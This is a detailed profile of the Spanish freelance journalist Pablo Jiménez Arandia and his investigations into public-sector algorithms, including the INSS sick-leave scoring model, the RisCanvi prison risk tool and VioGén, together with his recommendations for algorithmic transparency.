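# Pablo Jiménez Arandia, Spanish freelance journalist covering government algorithms

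## Who is Pablo Jiménez Arandia, and how did he come to report on government algorithms?

Pablo Jiménez Arandia is a Spanish freelance journalist, based in Barcelona, who investigates how public bodies use algorithms and artificial intelligence. The Pulitzer Center, a US non-profit that funds journalism, states in its profile *Pablo Jiménez Arandia* that he has reported on these systems since 2020, chiefly on their use in prisons, welfare policy and law enforcement. He writes for Spanish outlets such as El País and El Confidencial. He has also worked with Lighthouse Reports, a collective of investigative reporters, and AlgorithmWatch, a German NGO that studies automated systems.

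### The beat and its vocabulary

Reporters call this kind of work algorithmic accountability reporting. It investigates how an automated system works, whom it affects and who answers for it. In *Using Human Stories to Bring Critical Work on AI*, an essay for the non-profit Tactical Tech, Jiménez Arandia says a reporter might look into the data behind a bank's model for granting mortgages, or an obscure algorithm that guides the police of a small town. He argues that every such story has a technical part and a socio-political part, and that both deserve the same attention. A reporter needs to learn which variables go into a model, but also who ordered it, for what purpose, and which communities live with the results.

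Jiménez Arandia (2024) defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for making a calculation or solving a problem. The definition comes from *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic*, a guide for civil servants that he wrote for Lafede.cat, a federation of more than 120 Catalan organisations. Governments use algorithms in automated decision-making systems, which process data to make a decision or, more often in government, to inform an official who makes it.

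Some of these systems are simple. His example is a language school that sorts applications by family income, which a clerk could do with the same rule, only more slowly. Others produce a risk score, a number or level that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as reoffending or being attacked, based on statistical patterns in a whole population. The computer scientist Javier Sánchez Monedero, whom he quotes in the guide, objects that such models lose individual assessment entirely, which is acceptable for some purposes and not for others.

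Several Spanish public bodies use risk scores. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009, according to the Fundación Telefónica magazine Telos. It assigns each prisoner a risk level based on dozens of factors, including criminal record and conduct in prison. The results go to prison staff and to the judges who rule on requests such as a move to a more open regime. The Interior Ministry runs VioGén, which estimates the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A study of the ethics and law of crime prediction examines both systems (Cueto Santa Eugenia, 2025). The National Institute of Social Security (INSS), which manages sick-leave benefits, has a tool that estimates whether a worker on leave is ready to return.

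In all these cases, an official still formally makes the decision. But Jiménez Arandia argues in the guide that people tend to trust machines too much, which becomes a problem when the algorithm is wrong. A common error is the false positive, where a system wrongly flags a case, such as by marking a sick worker as fit to return. If the official accepts the flag, a decision about someone's income is based on a statistical mistake.

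Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because administrations seldom explain their systems. In Spain, a reporter's main tool is the freedom of information request, a formal request for public records under the transparency law 19/2013. An algorithm register, which is a public list of the algorithms an administration uses and each one's purpose, data and developer, would save some of that effort.

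### From general reporter to specialist

No profile of him names a university, a degree or an early employer. In the Tactical Tech essay, which he shared in August 2025, he says he has worked in journalism for nearly 15 years, so he must have started around 2010 or 2011. He had been a journalist for close to a decade before he began reporting on algorithms.

In 2020, a few months into the Covid pandemic, a Spanish non-profit commissioned him to make a documentary podcast about how algorithms and AI were affecting work and workers' rights. The subject ranged from delivery riders to unemployed people who label data to train AI models. By his own account, he "barely knew what an algorithm was" and had no training in data science. He found that there was a lot to investigate, and he has devoted most of his investigative work to the subject ever since. He tells this story to encourage reporters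 who find the beat intimidating, so he may be exaggerating how little he knew, but nothing else on record contradicts him.

The Pulitzer Center dates his reporting on the public sector from 2020, but the job he describes was about labour, and a good part of it concerned private companies. Neither he nor the Pulitzer Center identifies his first story on a government system. He probably began covering algorithms in general in 2020 and started reporting on their use in prisons, benefits and policing at some point in the next three years.

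In the author note to the January 2024 guide, Lafede.cat says he also worked for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. The note lists the Mobile World Capital Barcelona foundation among the partners in his research on AI and digitalisation. Both jobs therefore predate 2024, but the note contains no dates, job titles or tasks for either.

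His work is better documented from 2023, the year of the INSS investigation. By January 2024 he had also written the Lafede.cat guide and a book on algorithmic transparency for the Catalan government. Later that year he held fellowships at AlgorithmWatch and the Pulitzer Center.

He still describes himself as far from a technical expert, and his working method is largely designed to compensate for that. He nearly always begins with one or more freedom of information requests. If he knows little, he may ask a whole department for its reports on AI. If he already has a particular model in mind, he can ask for its data dictionaries (the lists of variables that feed it), the handbooks for the staff who use it, and the tests done before its launch. He takes replies that are too technical for him to a data reporter or a specialist he trusts.

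Then he looks for someone the system has affected, through NGOs, unions and public-interest lawyers who work with such people. The search takes time and sometimes fails. For a 2024 story on RisCanvi, an association of prisoners' relatives put him in touch with Jesús, a man the system had assessed, and the team built the story around his case. Jiménez Arandia thinks a person like Jesús keeps general readers interested, though a reporter with a stronger technical background might have led with the model.

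### The two podcasts

Lafede.cat names two podcasts as his: "La plataforma y yo" ("The Platform and I") and "Algoritmos y gobiernos" ("Algorithms and Governments").

"La plataforma y yo", a series on the future of work published by Digital Future Society, is better documented. *Interview with Sara Moreno in Digital Future Society*, a page from QUIT, a sociology research centre at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, credits "P. Jiménez" as director of the third episode, on cleaning and care work, dated 4 May 2021. It credits L. Moreno as creator of the series. Jiménez Arandia therefore directed at least one episode of a series that someone else created, a narrower role than the word "author" in the Lafede.cat note suggests.

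This is very probably the podcast that changed his career. The theme matches, and an episode came out less than a year after the commission. Mobile World Capital Barcelona also fits as the client. It is a foundation, which he could describe as a non-profit, and its site carries material from Digital Future Society, including an interview with a researcher on platform work in Spain. If this is the right podcast, it may also account for some or all of his work with the foundation. He has not named the client, though, so the link is an inference.

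Little information is available about "Algoritmos y gobiernos" beyond its title and his credit as author. It existed by January 2024, and its title fits his later field. The public profiles don't list its producer, episodes, release date or the systems it covered. A release date would help establish when he moved from covering platforms to covering the state.

He has continued to work in audio. *Pablo Jiménez Arandia*, a profile by the Catalan foundation Fundació Bofill, credits him with several documentary podcasts, while most other profiles mention two. In a January 2025 Bluesky post, he announced "False Positives", an investigative podcast from the news agency AFP and AlgorithmWatch that he had spent several months of 2024 working on.

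### The work with Virginia Eubanks

Several of his profiles mention the American author Virginia Eubanks as a partner in his investigations, but none names a joint article or explains what he did for her. Eubanks teaches political science at the University at Albany and wrote *Automating Inequality*, a book about how digital tools profile and punish poor people in the United States.

The most likely answer is *Not a Number*, a collection of oral histories from people around the world who have dealt with automated welfare systems. Eubanks is editing it with the media-justice organiser Andrea Quijada. Voice of Witness (2022), the US oral-history organisation behind the book, printed one of the testimonies in its magazine. It came from Sara Peavey, of Albuquerque, who lost her public health insurance in 2017 because she earned about 13 dollars a month too much, and found out from the front desk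 at a medical appointment. The editors also planned a multimedia series of investigative journalism to go with the book, which a reporter in Spain could have worked on.

The magazine's article on the project opens with a photograph credited to "Pablo Jiménez", which may connect him to it. The name is common in Spanish, and even if the credit is his, it would not show that he helped with the investigation. Eubanks's website, which also announces another book of hers for August 2026, still lists this one as forthcoming, so there is no published list of contributors to check. There is good evidence that he worked with Eubanks, and it is a reasonable guess that he worked on *Not a Number*.

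### Where he publishes, and who pays

Jiménez Arandia seems to have moved towards Spain's larger newsrooms over time. In January 2024 Lafede.cat listed his outlets as El Confidencial, AlgorithmWatch and El Salto Diario. That list did not include El País, which appears in the Green European Journal's *Pablo Jiménez Arandia* and in the Fundació Bofill's profile. The Pulitzer Center and Journalismfund.eu's *Pablo Jiménez Arandia*, last modified in December 2025, mention only two Spanish titles, El País and El Confidencial. Biographical notes are short, however, and people choose what goes into them.

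He worked on El Confidencial's 2024 RisCanvi story, headlined (in translation) "An algorithm defines the future of prisoners in Catalonia: now we know how it works". On 23 April 2024, the Green European Journal published his article "Dry Land for Thirsty Data", about technology companies that turned to Spain for their data centres after meeting resistance in northern Europe. In August 2025 he announced a special report in El País with previously unseen documents and testimony. AlgorithmWatch's page *Pablo Jimenez Arandia* lists two articles, one on Abu Dhabi's investment in Spanish AI and one on Spain's AI oversight agency. The profiles that mention El Salto Diario cite no article from it.

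Selling articles is unlikely to pay for this work on its own, because a records request can take months, the search for a witness may fail, and a newspaper normally buys only the finished piece. No source gives his fees or the budget of any investigation, but the list of organisations he has worked with shows how he spreads the cost.

Some of his work came from institutions rather than newsrooms, including the commissioned 2020 podcast, the guide, the book and the ITU job. Such work can give a freelancer knowledge and contacts for later stories. His Tactical Tech essay is part of a journalism initiative that carries the European Union's standard disclaimer, which suggests that public money indirectly helped fund it.

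A partner's grant also supported his reporting on government algorithms. The Pulitzer Center lists "Spain's AI Doctor", the story on the INSS tool, under a project it supported called "Unlocking Europe's Welfare Fraud Algorithms". It labels Gabriel Geiger as the grantee on the project's methodology article. An older profile in the Pulitzer Center's network, the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Pablo Jiménez Arandia*, describes Jiménez Arandia as a "guest contributor" who had worked with Lighthouse Reports. These entries suggest that he first received Pulitzer Center funding through other people's projects. By 2024 he had his own fellowship there, which gives a freelancer more say over what to investigate and for how long.

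The Catalan government published Jiménez Arandia's book on transparency, and it also runs the prisons that use RisCanvi. A reporter who depends on institutions for part of his income could be tempted to go easy on them. He doesn't seem to have done so here. The book was already out by January 2024, and that same year he and his colleagues obtained technical details of RisCanvi, reconstructed how it calculates its scores and published the result.

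## How did he uncover the algorithm that scores workers on sick leave?

In April 2023 El Confidencial published a four-part series about an AI system that the INSS had been using for five years, largely in secret. Jiménez Arandia had worked on the story with Lighthouse Reports for about a year. Lighthouse Reports' *Spain's AI Doctor* summarizes the series and its methods, and he also described the reporting in slides for Dataharvest, a European conference for investigative journalists.

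### From an inside source to a partial answer

In *How I found out about an AI system used by the Spanish*, Jiménez Arandia dates the start of his investigation to April 2022, when he had an inside source who was open to talking. Lighthouse Reports gives the same month but says the investigation started with an INSS white paper about turning to "big data to fight fraud". It is unclear from these accounts which came first, or whether one led him to the other.

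In May he sent a press request and got a four-line answer. In September he filed a request under the transparency law for technical documents on the agency's algorithms.

Meanwhile he looked for the INSS's medical inspectors, the doctors who examine workers on leave and can send them back to work. After searching LinkedIn and making unsuccessful calls, he eventually reached some who received the algorithm's scores. He could learn from technical documents what went into the models, but he had to ask the inspectors whether anyone used the scores.

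The agency answered the records request in December. It refused much of what the team had asked for, and later refused to answer questions, but it released a small set of technical documents, including the list of variables in the models and some evaluations of their performance. The team showed these documents to outside experts and, with El Confidencial, interviewed more than a dozen ministry officials and medical inspectors. Lighthouse Reports says it spent ten months obtaining the documents and three months working with the newspaper on the series.

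Jiménez Arandia clearly had a central part in the discovery. The title of his talk presents it as his own, and he lists the four El Confidencial articles as its publications. But he gives no bylines for them, and Lighthouse Reports names no reporters in its summary. This evidence is enough to credit him with finding and reporting the story as part of a team, but not with writing any particular article.

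### What the models do

In 2018, the INSS deployed two machine-learning models that had learned patterns from the records of earlier sick leaves. Their variables include the worker's gender, age, place of residence and medical diagnosis. The agency built the models with fraud-detection software for governments from SAS, a US company. ViewNext, a Spanish subsidiary of IBM, installed it. Lighthouse Reports estimates from a tender that the agency paid at least one million euros. Staff called the result the "SAS criteria".

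The models' official names, Primeras Citas ("First Appointments") and Citas Sucesivas ("Subsequent Appointments"), appear in a later ruling by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, titled *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024). The names suggest that the first model covers workers whom no INSS inspector has yet examined, and the second covers those an inspector has already seen.

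Each model estimates how likely a leave is to end in a medical discharge, which in Spain means a doctor declares the worker fit to return. The inspectors receive the scores and, in principle, use them to choose whom to call in first. They then examine the worker and decide whether the leave should continue.

In a leaflet about its text-message appointments, the INSS (2025) warns workers that it will suspend the benefit of anyone who fails to attend. The agency ends the benefit if the worker doesn't justify the absence within ten working days.

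It is less clear whether the models look for fraud. The white paper presented them that way, and Lighthouse Reports describes them as guessing who might be "shirking work and defrauding the state". Jiménez Arandia's slides mention shirking in the title but describe the task as predicting which workers are ready to return. A worker can be ready to return without having cheated anyone, for example after recovering from an operation two weeks early, before a doctor has closed the leave. The later official documents all describe a tool for predicting discharges, so "ready to return" is the more accurate description. The language of fraud may come partly from the software, which SAS sold for detecting fraud, and partly from the agency's own publicity.

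### What the series reported

The first article, whose headline translates as "Social Security uses a secret AI to track sick leave and hunt fraud", dealt with the technical documents. Experts who read the evaluations told the team that the system produced many false positives. Ana Valdivia, who studies AI governance at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the results "poor" and "unbalanced". The Olive Press' *How Spain's Social Security system is using artificial intelligence to identify fraudulent* (2023), a summary in an English-language newspaper in Spain, attributed those two words to an internal investigation, apparently by mistake, which made an outside expert's criticism look like the agency's own admission. Senior INSS officials did concede to the reporters that the algorithms were "not accurate".

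For the second article, the team asked what the system had achieved after five years. The INSS had expected it to catch widespread fraud and cut spending, but the reporters found little sign that it had done either. One inspector said that colleagues who worked with the tool every day "are not able to explain what it is". Another, asked how useful it was, said "it would be more helpful if we had more staff". The headline quoted someone describing the service as close to collapse.

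The third article set out the questions that the INSS had left open. One was whether the agency could lawfully use health data in the models, since European law protects such data more strictly than ordinary personal data. The law allows some uses, and an agency that pays sick-leave benefits has to handle diagnoses, but it is harder to say whether it may use them to rank people. The reporters also asked whether the models flagged some demographic groups more often than others, and the INSS refused to answer. The question was reasonable because gender and place of residence are both inputs, but the series had no evidence that the models discriminated.

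The last article was about the Netherlands, where Lighthouse Reports had already investigated the digital profiling of poor neighbourhoods. It warned about what can happen when nobody checks such systems.

The evidence for the system's poor quality is fairly strong because it comes from the agency's own evaluations, its officials and the inspectors. The evidence that it harmed workers is weaker. Lighthouse Reports writes that the system was "potentially pushing patients back to work who aren't ready", but mentions no such case in its summary. The inspectors played the role that Jesús would play in the RisCanvi story a year later.

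The two main criticisms are also in some tension, because scores that inspectors find useless and ignore can't send many sick people back to work. Both could be true in different offices, or the tool might determine who gets a summons without influencing the examination. The inspectors quoted in the series don't sound like people who trust a machine too much, the danger Jiménez Arandia stresses in his guide for civil servants. But they are only a few people, and they had agreed to talk to a reporter.

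### The missing error rate

Lighthouse Reports' summary does not include the number of false positives. In February 2024, Social Security's IT department disclosed some performance figures in reply to a foundation's records request. The transparency council later removed the foundation's name from its ruling. The department had compared the model's predictions with the inspectors' final decisions. The model had picked out 77% of the leaves that inspectors ended, and the department considered the 23% it missed an acceptable margin of error.

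This figure shows how many of the recovered workers the model found, but not how many sick workers it wrongly flagged too.

The department could report the same 77% whether the model flags many people who are still ill or only a few. Suppose that 1,000 people are on leave and that inspectors would discharge 100 of them if they examined everyone. A model that finds 77% of discharges flags 77 of these 100 people. If it also flags 300 people who are still ill, the agency summons 377 workers, about four in five of whom are not fit to work. If it instead flags only 30 people who are still ill, the agency summons 107 workers, fewer than three in ten of whom are unfit.

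The example also shows why an agency and a worker might judge the same model differently. If inspectors picked people at random, one examination in ten would end in a discharge. With the worse of the two invented models, about one in five would. The agency would double its inspectors' success rate, but 300 sick people would face an examination they didn't need, and perhaps a wrong discharge.

Another weakness of the department's test is that it treats the inspector's decision as the correct answer. Inspectors receive the scores, so a high score could influence the decision that is later used as proof that the model was right. The department did not say whether the inspectors in its test had seen the scores. It did say that comparing scores with outcomes helped in "confirming and reinforcing" the inspectors' decisions, in which case the scores and the decisions were being used as evidence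 for each other.

### The agency's case

The best argument for the system is that inspectors need some way to choose which workers to examine. Jiménez Arandia says millions of sick-leave records come under scrutiny each year, and the inspectors he interviewed complained of staff shortages. Nobody was going to examine every worker, and any other way of choosing would have made mistakes too. The job is also hard for humans. A chapter on sick-leave control in *Los nuevos derechos digitales laborales de las personas trabajadoras en España*, a book on digital rights at work, identifies two weak points in managing the benefit: establishing that the diagnosis is correct and that the illness really prevents the person from working.

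The IT department makes a version of this argument in its replies, saying that the model decides nothing and only helps inspectors organise their appointments. It denies that the model gives a score for discharge or no discharge, although its next sentence refers to "the model's score". It seems to mean that the score sets the order of examinations and the doctor decides the result. That fairly describes the formal procedure, and it makes Lighthouse Reports' claim that the system "makes high stakes decisions about millions" look too strong. But a poor ranking still wastes the time of scarce inspectors and leads to summonses for people who are ill.

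Comparing the model's results with the agency's results without it would do much to show whether the tool is useful. If examinations chosen by the model end in discharge much more often than others, the tool is useful to the agency despite its errors. The department says it makes this comparison, but it has given no figures in its published replies of 2024 and 2026.

### The fight over the code

In December 2023, eight months after the series, the foundation that received the 77% figure also requested the source code of both models. The IT department released a functional description and a sample of test cases but refused to release the code, citing intellectual property. It later also objected that the models ran to about 1.72 million lines of code and that nobody could run them without software licences and the original data.

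The foundation replied that public employees had developed the models, so no outside company had property to protect. This seems to conflict with the reporters' finding that ViewNext did the work. Perhaps the contractor installed the SAS software and the department's own staff built the models with it. The department said only that the models came from a commercial tool it had bought.

On 24 September 2024 the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno sided with the foundation and gave the ministry ten working days to hand over the code. It reasoned that intellectual property limits what a person may do with the code, such as selling it, but does not by itself stop them from seeing it. The ministry had also failed to explain what concrete harm disclosure would cause. The council weighed the ministry's case against the public's interest in checking models that directly affect benefits.

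The ministry could still have gone to court. Its defence had relied on two earlier judgments that let public bodies keep source code secret. One concerned a program that the Madrid region used to draw selection panels by lot. The other concerned BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The BOSCO judgment no longer helps the ministry. The Supreme Court ordered the release of BOSCO's code in September 2025, according to *Estudio de los modelos comparados de utilización o afectación en el sistema* (2026) by Oficina C, the Spanish parliament's science advice office.

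### Still in use in 2026

The most recent official document on the system is the *Resolución en materia de acceso a la información*, which the Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social, the social security IT department, issued on 26 March 2026 in answer to another records request. The department removed the applicant's name, so it is unclear whether Jiménez Arandia made the request. The request concerns a gradient-boosting model that ranks cases for first appointments. Gradient boosting is a common machine-learning method that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. The department last updated this model in November 2020 and still uses it.

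This is very probably a revised version of one of the two models from 2018. It has the same name and purpose as one of the pair in the 2024 ruling, and the word "updated" implies that an earlier version existed. However, neither document gives a launch date for it, and Lighthouse Reports does not name the method behind the 2018 models, so the department could have replaced the original in 2020 and kept the name. If nobody has changed the model since November 2020, the version in use in 2026 is the one inspectors were using when Jiménez Arandia began looking for them, and his series did not lead the agency to retrain it.

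The applicant had studied technical documents from earlier requests and found that the worker's province carried the most weight in the model. On a relative scale, province scored 1.0 and the median duration of a leave scored 0.034, about thirty times less. The department, which had previously described expected duration as the main criterion, replied that the variables work in combination, that the figure does not mean province is thirty times more decisive, and that province may reflect differences in how local offices operate.

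The last point is plausible, but if some offices end leaves more readily than others, a model trained on their decisions will reflect the offices' habits as well as the workers' health. Two people with the same illness could then have different chances of being summoned because of where they live. The applicant asked for the number the model assigns to each province, and the department answered that no province has its own probability.

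The department gave even less detail about sex. The applicant had asked for any internal study that tested for discrimination, because the model uses sex both on its own and in an indicator that combines it with diagnosis. The Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social said the system includes supervision mechanisms to guarantee non-discrimination, and that an impact assessment had found none of the uses prohibited by the EU's AI regulation. It cited no test comparing results for men and women. Three years after El Confidencial's third article, the question about bias remains unanswered.

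The department also withheld its monthly performance reports, arguing that they could help people manipulate the system and that the law protects inspection work. In an earlier reply, it had released some aggregate statistics for the first half of 2025. It defended not retraining the model by saying that the tool brings "significant operational improvements" and that its monitoring had found no decline serious enough to require immediate retraining. That may be true, but the department refuses to publish the reports that would prove it, and in 2023 officials from the same system had privately been much less confident.

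AI systems that the EU regulation doesn't prohibit can still be classed as high-risk, which means they must meet standards for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Oficina C says an AI system that manages access to benefits would normally fall into this category. It found no evidence that Spanish Social Security uses AI in that way, and it classes the INSS tool as a predictive one that sets priorities for review. Whether the high-risk rules apply may therefore depend on whether choosing who gets examined counts as part of deciding who keeps a benefit.

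Oficina C found that the reliability of predictive models is often limited or poorly demonstrated. It cites an experiment in which 160 teams tried to predict events in people's lives, such as a family's financial hardship, and did only slightly better than very simple models. Valdivia was among the 13 experts it consulted.

Predictive scoring of sick leave is also reaching Spain's regional health services, which have their own medical inspectors. Funding criteria for 2026, available from umivale Activa, a mutual insurer that works with Social Security, set aside 3% for predictive analysis. Most of that share depends on how many cases a health service responds to, out of those it is sent. The variables include duration, sex, age, illness and occupation. They overlap with those the INSS disclosed to the reporters in 2022, although this may be a different tool.

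## What has he said about prison and police risk scores, and what does he ask of public bodies?

El Confidencial's 2024 story on RisCanvi went further than the INSS series because the team rebuilt the calculation itself. Jiménez Arandia (2025) explained in a February Bluesky post that such systems are relatively easy to recreate because they are simple. He and his colleagues started from the real case of Jesús, who was then on parole. He also mentioned a similar reconstruction by Civio, a Spanish investigative newsroom. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) covers a table of risk variables that prison officials developed in the early 1990s with researchers from the Complutense University.

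### How RisCanvi calculates a risk

Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist whose research group developed RisCanvi, told El País (2021) that the tool is not very complex. His group used basic multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The tool's 43 items came from an analysis of 800 cases and include the prisoner's criminal record, addictions, and family and social ties outside prison.

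RisCanvi has a short version, called Screening, and a full version with all 43 factors. Both estimate five risks: that a prisoner will self-harm, be violent in prison, break the terms of the sentence (by not returning from leave, for example), reoffend, or reoffend violently. Each risk has its own formula, which uses only some of the factors.

Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, covers two kinds of calculation, a weighted sum and a logistic regression. A weighted sum multiplies each factor's number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression starts from a similar sum, S, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−S). Cut-off points then turn the result into low, medium or high risk.

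A prisoner can therefore improve a score only through factors that can change, such as drug use or conduct in prison, and only if the formula for that risk includes them. Past convictions still count, however well the person behaves. The administration can also move someone from medium to high risk by changing a cut-off, even if nothing about the person has changed.

This is why a single case works well as an explanation. Anyone who has the weights can change one answer on a prisoner's form and see how the total changes. But you can't tell from one case how often the system is wrong. That requires outcomes for many prisoners, which the auditors had.

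### What the audit found

The Catalan Justice Department commissioned the audit in 2023, and Dribia Data Research delivered it on 9 January 2024. The audit measures general accuracy with the AUC. For reoffending, for example, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Risk | AUC, short version | AUC, full version | Rated high by the full version, among those who did it | Rated high by the full version, among those who did not |
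|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.85 | 0.80 | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| Violence in prison | 0.76 | 0.75 | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| Breaking the sentence | 0.57 | 0.64 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.65 | 18.7% | 6.4% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 0.68 | 27.7% | 9.9% |

The scores did worst at predicting which prisoners would break their sentences. The short version rated none of the prisoners who did so as high risk. The full version rated 44% of them as high risk, but this happens in only about 0.5% of cases. Out of 1,000 prisoners, five would break their sentence, and the full version would rate two of them as high risk, along with about 236 of the other 995. Fewer than one in a hundred of the prisoners rated high risk would break their sentence. That is still nearly double the average, so the score is somewhat informative, but a judge who took "high risk" to mean that a prisoner would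 break their sentence would almost always be wrong.

The full version misses far more people who reoffend than it catches. The auditors say the cut-offs generally favour a low rate of false positives, which inevitably means many missed cases. But their figures count reoffenders rated medium risk as missed, and staff may have acted on some of those ratings. The auditors also examined only the algorithm's results, not the protocol that staff follow afterwards.

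These results complicate the criticism in Jiménez Arandia's guide for Lafede.cat, published the same month, which warns that RisCanvi can lead judges to unfair decisions on matters as vital as parole. That can certainly happen to a prisoner wrongly rated high-risk, but the audit suggests that the share of reoffenders rated too low is much larger than the share of non-reoffenders rated too high. Dribia concluded that no choice of cut-offs would do well on every measure, and it advised against setting them on purely algorithmic grounds. Setting them requires deciding how many people may wrongly lose a chance of release to prevent one more crime, which statistics can't settle.

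The guide also reports a warning from NGOs and lawyers that RisCanvi's social data may perpetuate discrimination in Catalan prisons. The audit, however, found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, although errors were somewhat more common for prisoners under 30 in three of the five risks. The short version did worse, underestimating the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and the under-30s and making more errors in predicting reoffending by foreigners. The full version also produced more false positives for people convicted of property crimes. Poverty and property crime often go together, so the NGOs' concern may be partly justified.

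The Justice Department has described the audit more favorably. It told the Catalan newspaper Ara that the auditors had found a "robust predictive capacity" comparable to that of similar tools abroad (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*). Government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80%. The auditors do call the AUC values comparable to those of foreign systems, citing 0.70 for COMPAS in the United States and about 0.75 for OASys in the United Kingdom, but RisCanvi's values for reoffending are a little lower than both. The 75% to 80% may come from the AUC for violence in prison and self-harm, in which case it is not a success rate. The department also told Ara that it was working on a new calibration.

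### His record on VioGén

Jiménez Arandia has published much less about VioGén. The Pulitzer Center lists law enforcement among his subjects, but none of his profiles cites an article he wrote on this system. The best-known early piece, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), is by Michele Catanzaro, not Jiménez Arandia, who later held a fellowship at AlgorithmWatch. Catanzaro also published the story, with the same opening, on the German site Reframetech as *AlgoRail in Spain* (2020).

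Jiménez Arandia comments briefly in the Lafede.cat guide, where he makes two criticisms. He says women who report violence lack legal and psychological support, which affects the answers fed into the algorithm. He also says police officers have too little training in gender violence to collect and record those answers well. He attributes the first criticism to existing research on the system and presents neither as his own discovery. The guide's sources include *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that audits algorithms.

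Another source is a podcast episode on VioGén from Digital Future Society, which published "La plataforma y yo". The guide lists it as chapter four but doesn't name the series. It may well belong to "Algoritmos y gobiernos", the second podcast credited to Jiménez Arandia, since the subject and likely publisher both match, but no credit confirms this. If it does, it is probably his fullest reporting on VioGén.

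Catanzaro's reporting supports both criticisms. A police officer goes through a form with the woman, marking each item (39 in the version he describes) as present or absent. The items cover earlier assaults, the aggressor's traits and the woman's own vulnerability. A formula then computes the score, which the police use to choose protection measures, from occasional discreet checks to guarding her house. Officers can also draw on police databases, witnesses and physical evidence, and they fill in a second form with her at later meetings. But much still depends on what she says in the first interview. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, recalled a woman who reported her husband for taking her car keys and was too frightened to say anything else. He killed her the next day. A better formula alone would probably not have helped her, because she had reported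 so little.

The Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children in 2017, well under one per station. The 2004 law behind VioGén had called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but austerity after the 2008 crisis cut the process short. Farías Pereira (2024) argues that stereotypes about victims in criminal law can distort the data collection and therefore how the system works.

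Catanzaro's article is also relevant to Jiménez Arandia's general warning that people trust machines too much. Officers can raise a score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. They may have trusted the score blindly, or they may have thought about it and agreed, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

VioGén's defenders have a reasonable case. Pueyo, who developed RisCanvi and has advised on VioGén, thinks the system should be judged on how well it predicts new assaults, not killings, which are extremely rare. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, puts the chance of a killing after a report at about one in ten thousand. His team measured an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 in 2017. But a leaked judicial document showed that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had a low or non-specific risk rating.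 If most women who report get such ratings, most killings could fall in that group even when the system ranks risk well. The figure still makes a low rating a poor reason to leave a woman without protection.

In 2019 the Interior Ministry added a second calculation to VioGén for lethal attacks, which can raise the overall score automatically. After a New York Times investigation in 2024, it presented a new version, VioGén 2, which an interviewee in Telos says is supposed to assess the risk of renewed violence more accurately. Neither change addresses the shortage of support and training that Jiménez Arandia wrote about.

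### What he asks of public bodies

He has set out his ideas on public algorithms in a book and in the guide published by Lafede.cat. The Catalan government published the book, *Transparència algorítmica al sector públic* ("Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector"), in 2023 in its series on open government. The guide lists the book among its sources and contains recommendations that any administration could adapt.

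The guide quotes three experts at length: Sánchez Monedero, the communication researcher Sara Suárez-Gonzalo, and Paula Boet, an adviser on urban policy at Barcelona City Council. Lafede.cat credits all three with contributing to the text and reviewing it, so their agreement with Jiménez Arandia is not an independent check on his views. Boet goes further than he does, saying that predictive policing and fraud detection are uses nobody should even consider. Jiménez Arandia reports that many experts reject predictive systems in prisons and policing, but he doesn't ask for the abolition of RisCanvi or VioGén.

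Jiménez Arandia wants an administration to define the problem first, and only then to ask whether automation would help. He says a complex algorithm or an AI is useful "on few occasions". He argues that marketing and the myth that digitising is always a good idea lead senior officials to sign contracts worth millions for products that have never proved useful. He cites governments in the United States and China that dropped predictive policing after failing to show that it reduced crime. Sánchez Monedero adds that administrations sometimes forget to define what it would mean for a system to work.

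The RisCanvi audit provides some evidence against this advice. Dribia trained a new model with CatBoost, which, like the INSS model, uses gradient boosting. Its AUC was 3% to 30% higher than the existing formula's. At the same rate of false positives, it identified 10 to 20 percentage points more of the prisoners who reoffended or had another incident. Or it could identify as many as before while reducing wrong high ratings by 20% to 50%. The auditors say the model can also show how much each factor contributed to a particular prisoner's result, so greater complexity need not make a score harder to explain.

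However, the firm that tested the new model also built it, and had more data than RisCanvi's designers. Its summary gives no results for a simple formula refitted to the same data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the model's complexity. Jiménez Arandia's advice is sound for an administration deciding whether to automate at all, but less useful for one that already has a mediocre score and could have a better one.

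Jiménez Arandia wants affected communities and human rights groups to help decide a system's purpose, how to monitor it and what to do when it fails. He wants them to stay involved throughout the system's life, and administrations to pay for what that requires. He argues that a programmer is unlikely to know what life is like for a woman who has migrated to Catalonia alone. He suggests online platforms and citizens' assemblies, though he recognises that online platforms exclude people with poor internet access. They would exclude a great many prisoners, and the guide doesn't explain how prisoners could take part in decisions about RisCanvi.

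He writes that an algorithm can do well on paper and be a disaster in the real world, so an administration should study its likely harms before launch, repeat the study regularly and publish the results. Publication matters because outsiders can examine very little of an assessment that an agency only mentions, as the social security IT department did with the INSS model.

Jiménez Arandia prefers audits by independent researchers, regulators with real autonomy, civil organisations and journalists. He thinks technology companies that audit their own systems have a conflict of interest, and that consultancies that charge high fees are not much more credible. As a journalist who investigates these systems, he has some interest in this recommendation.

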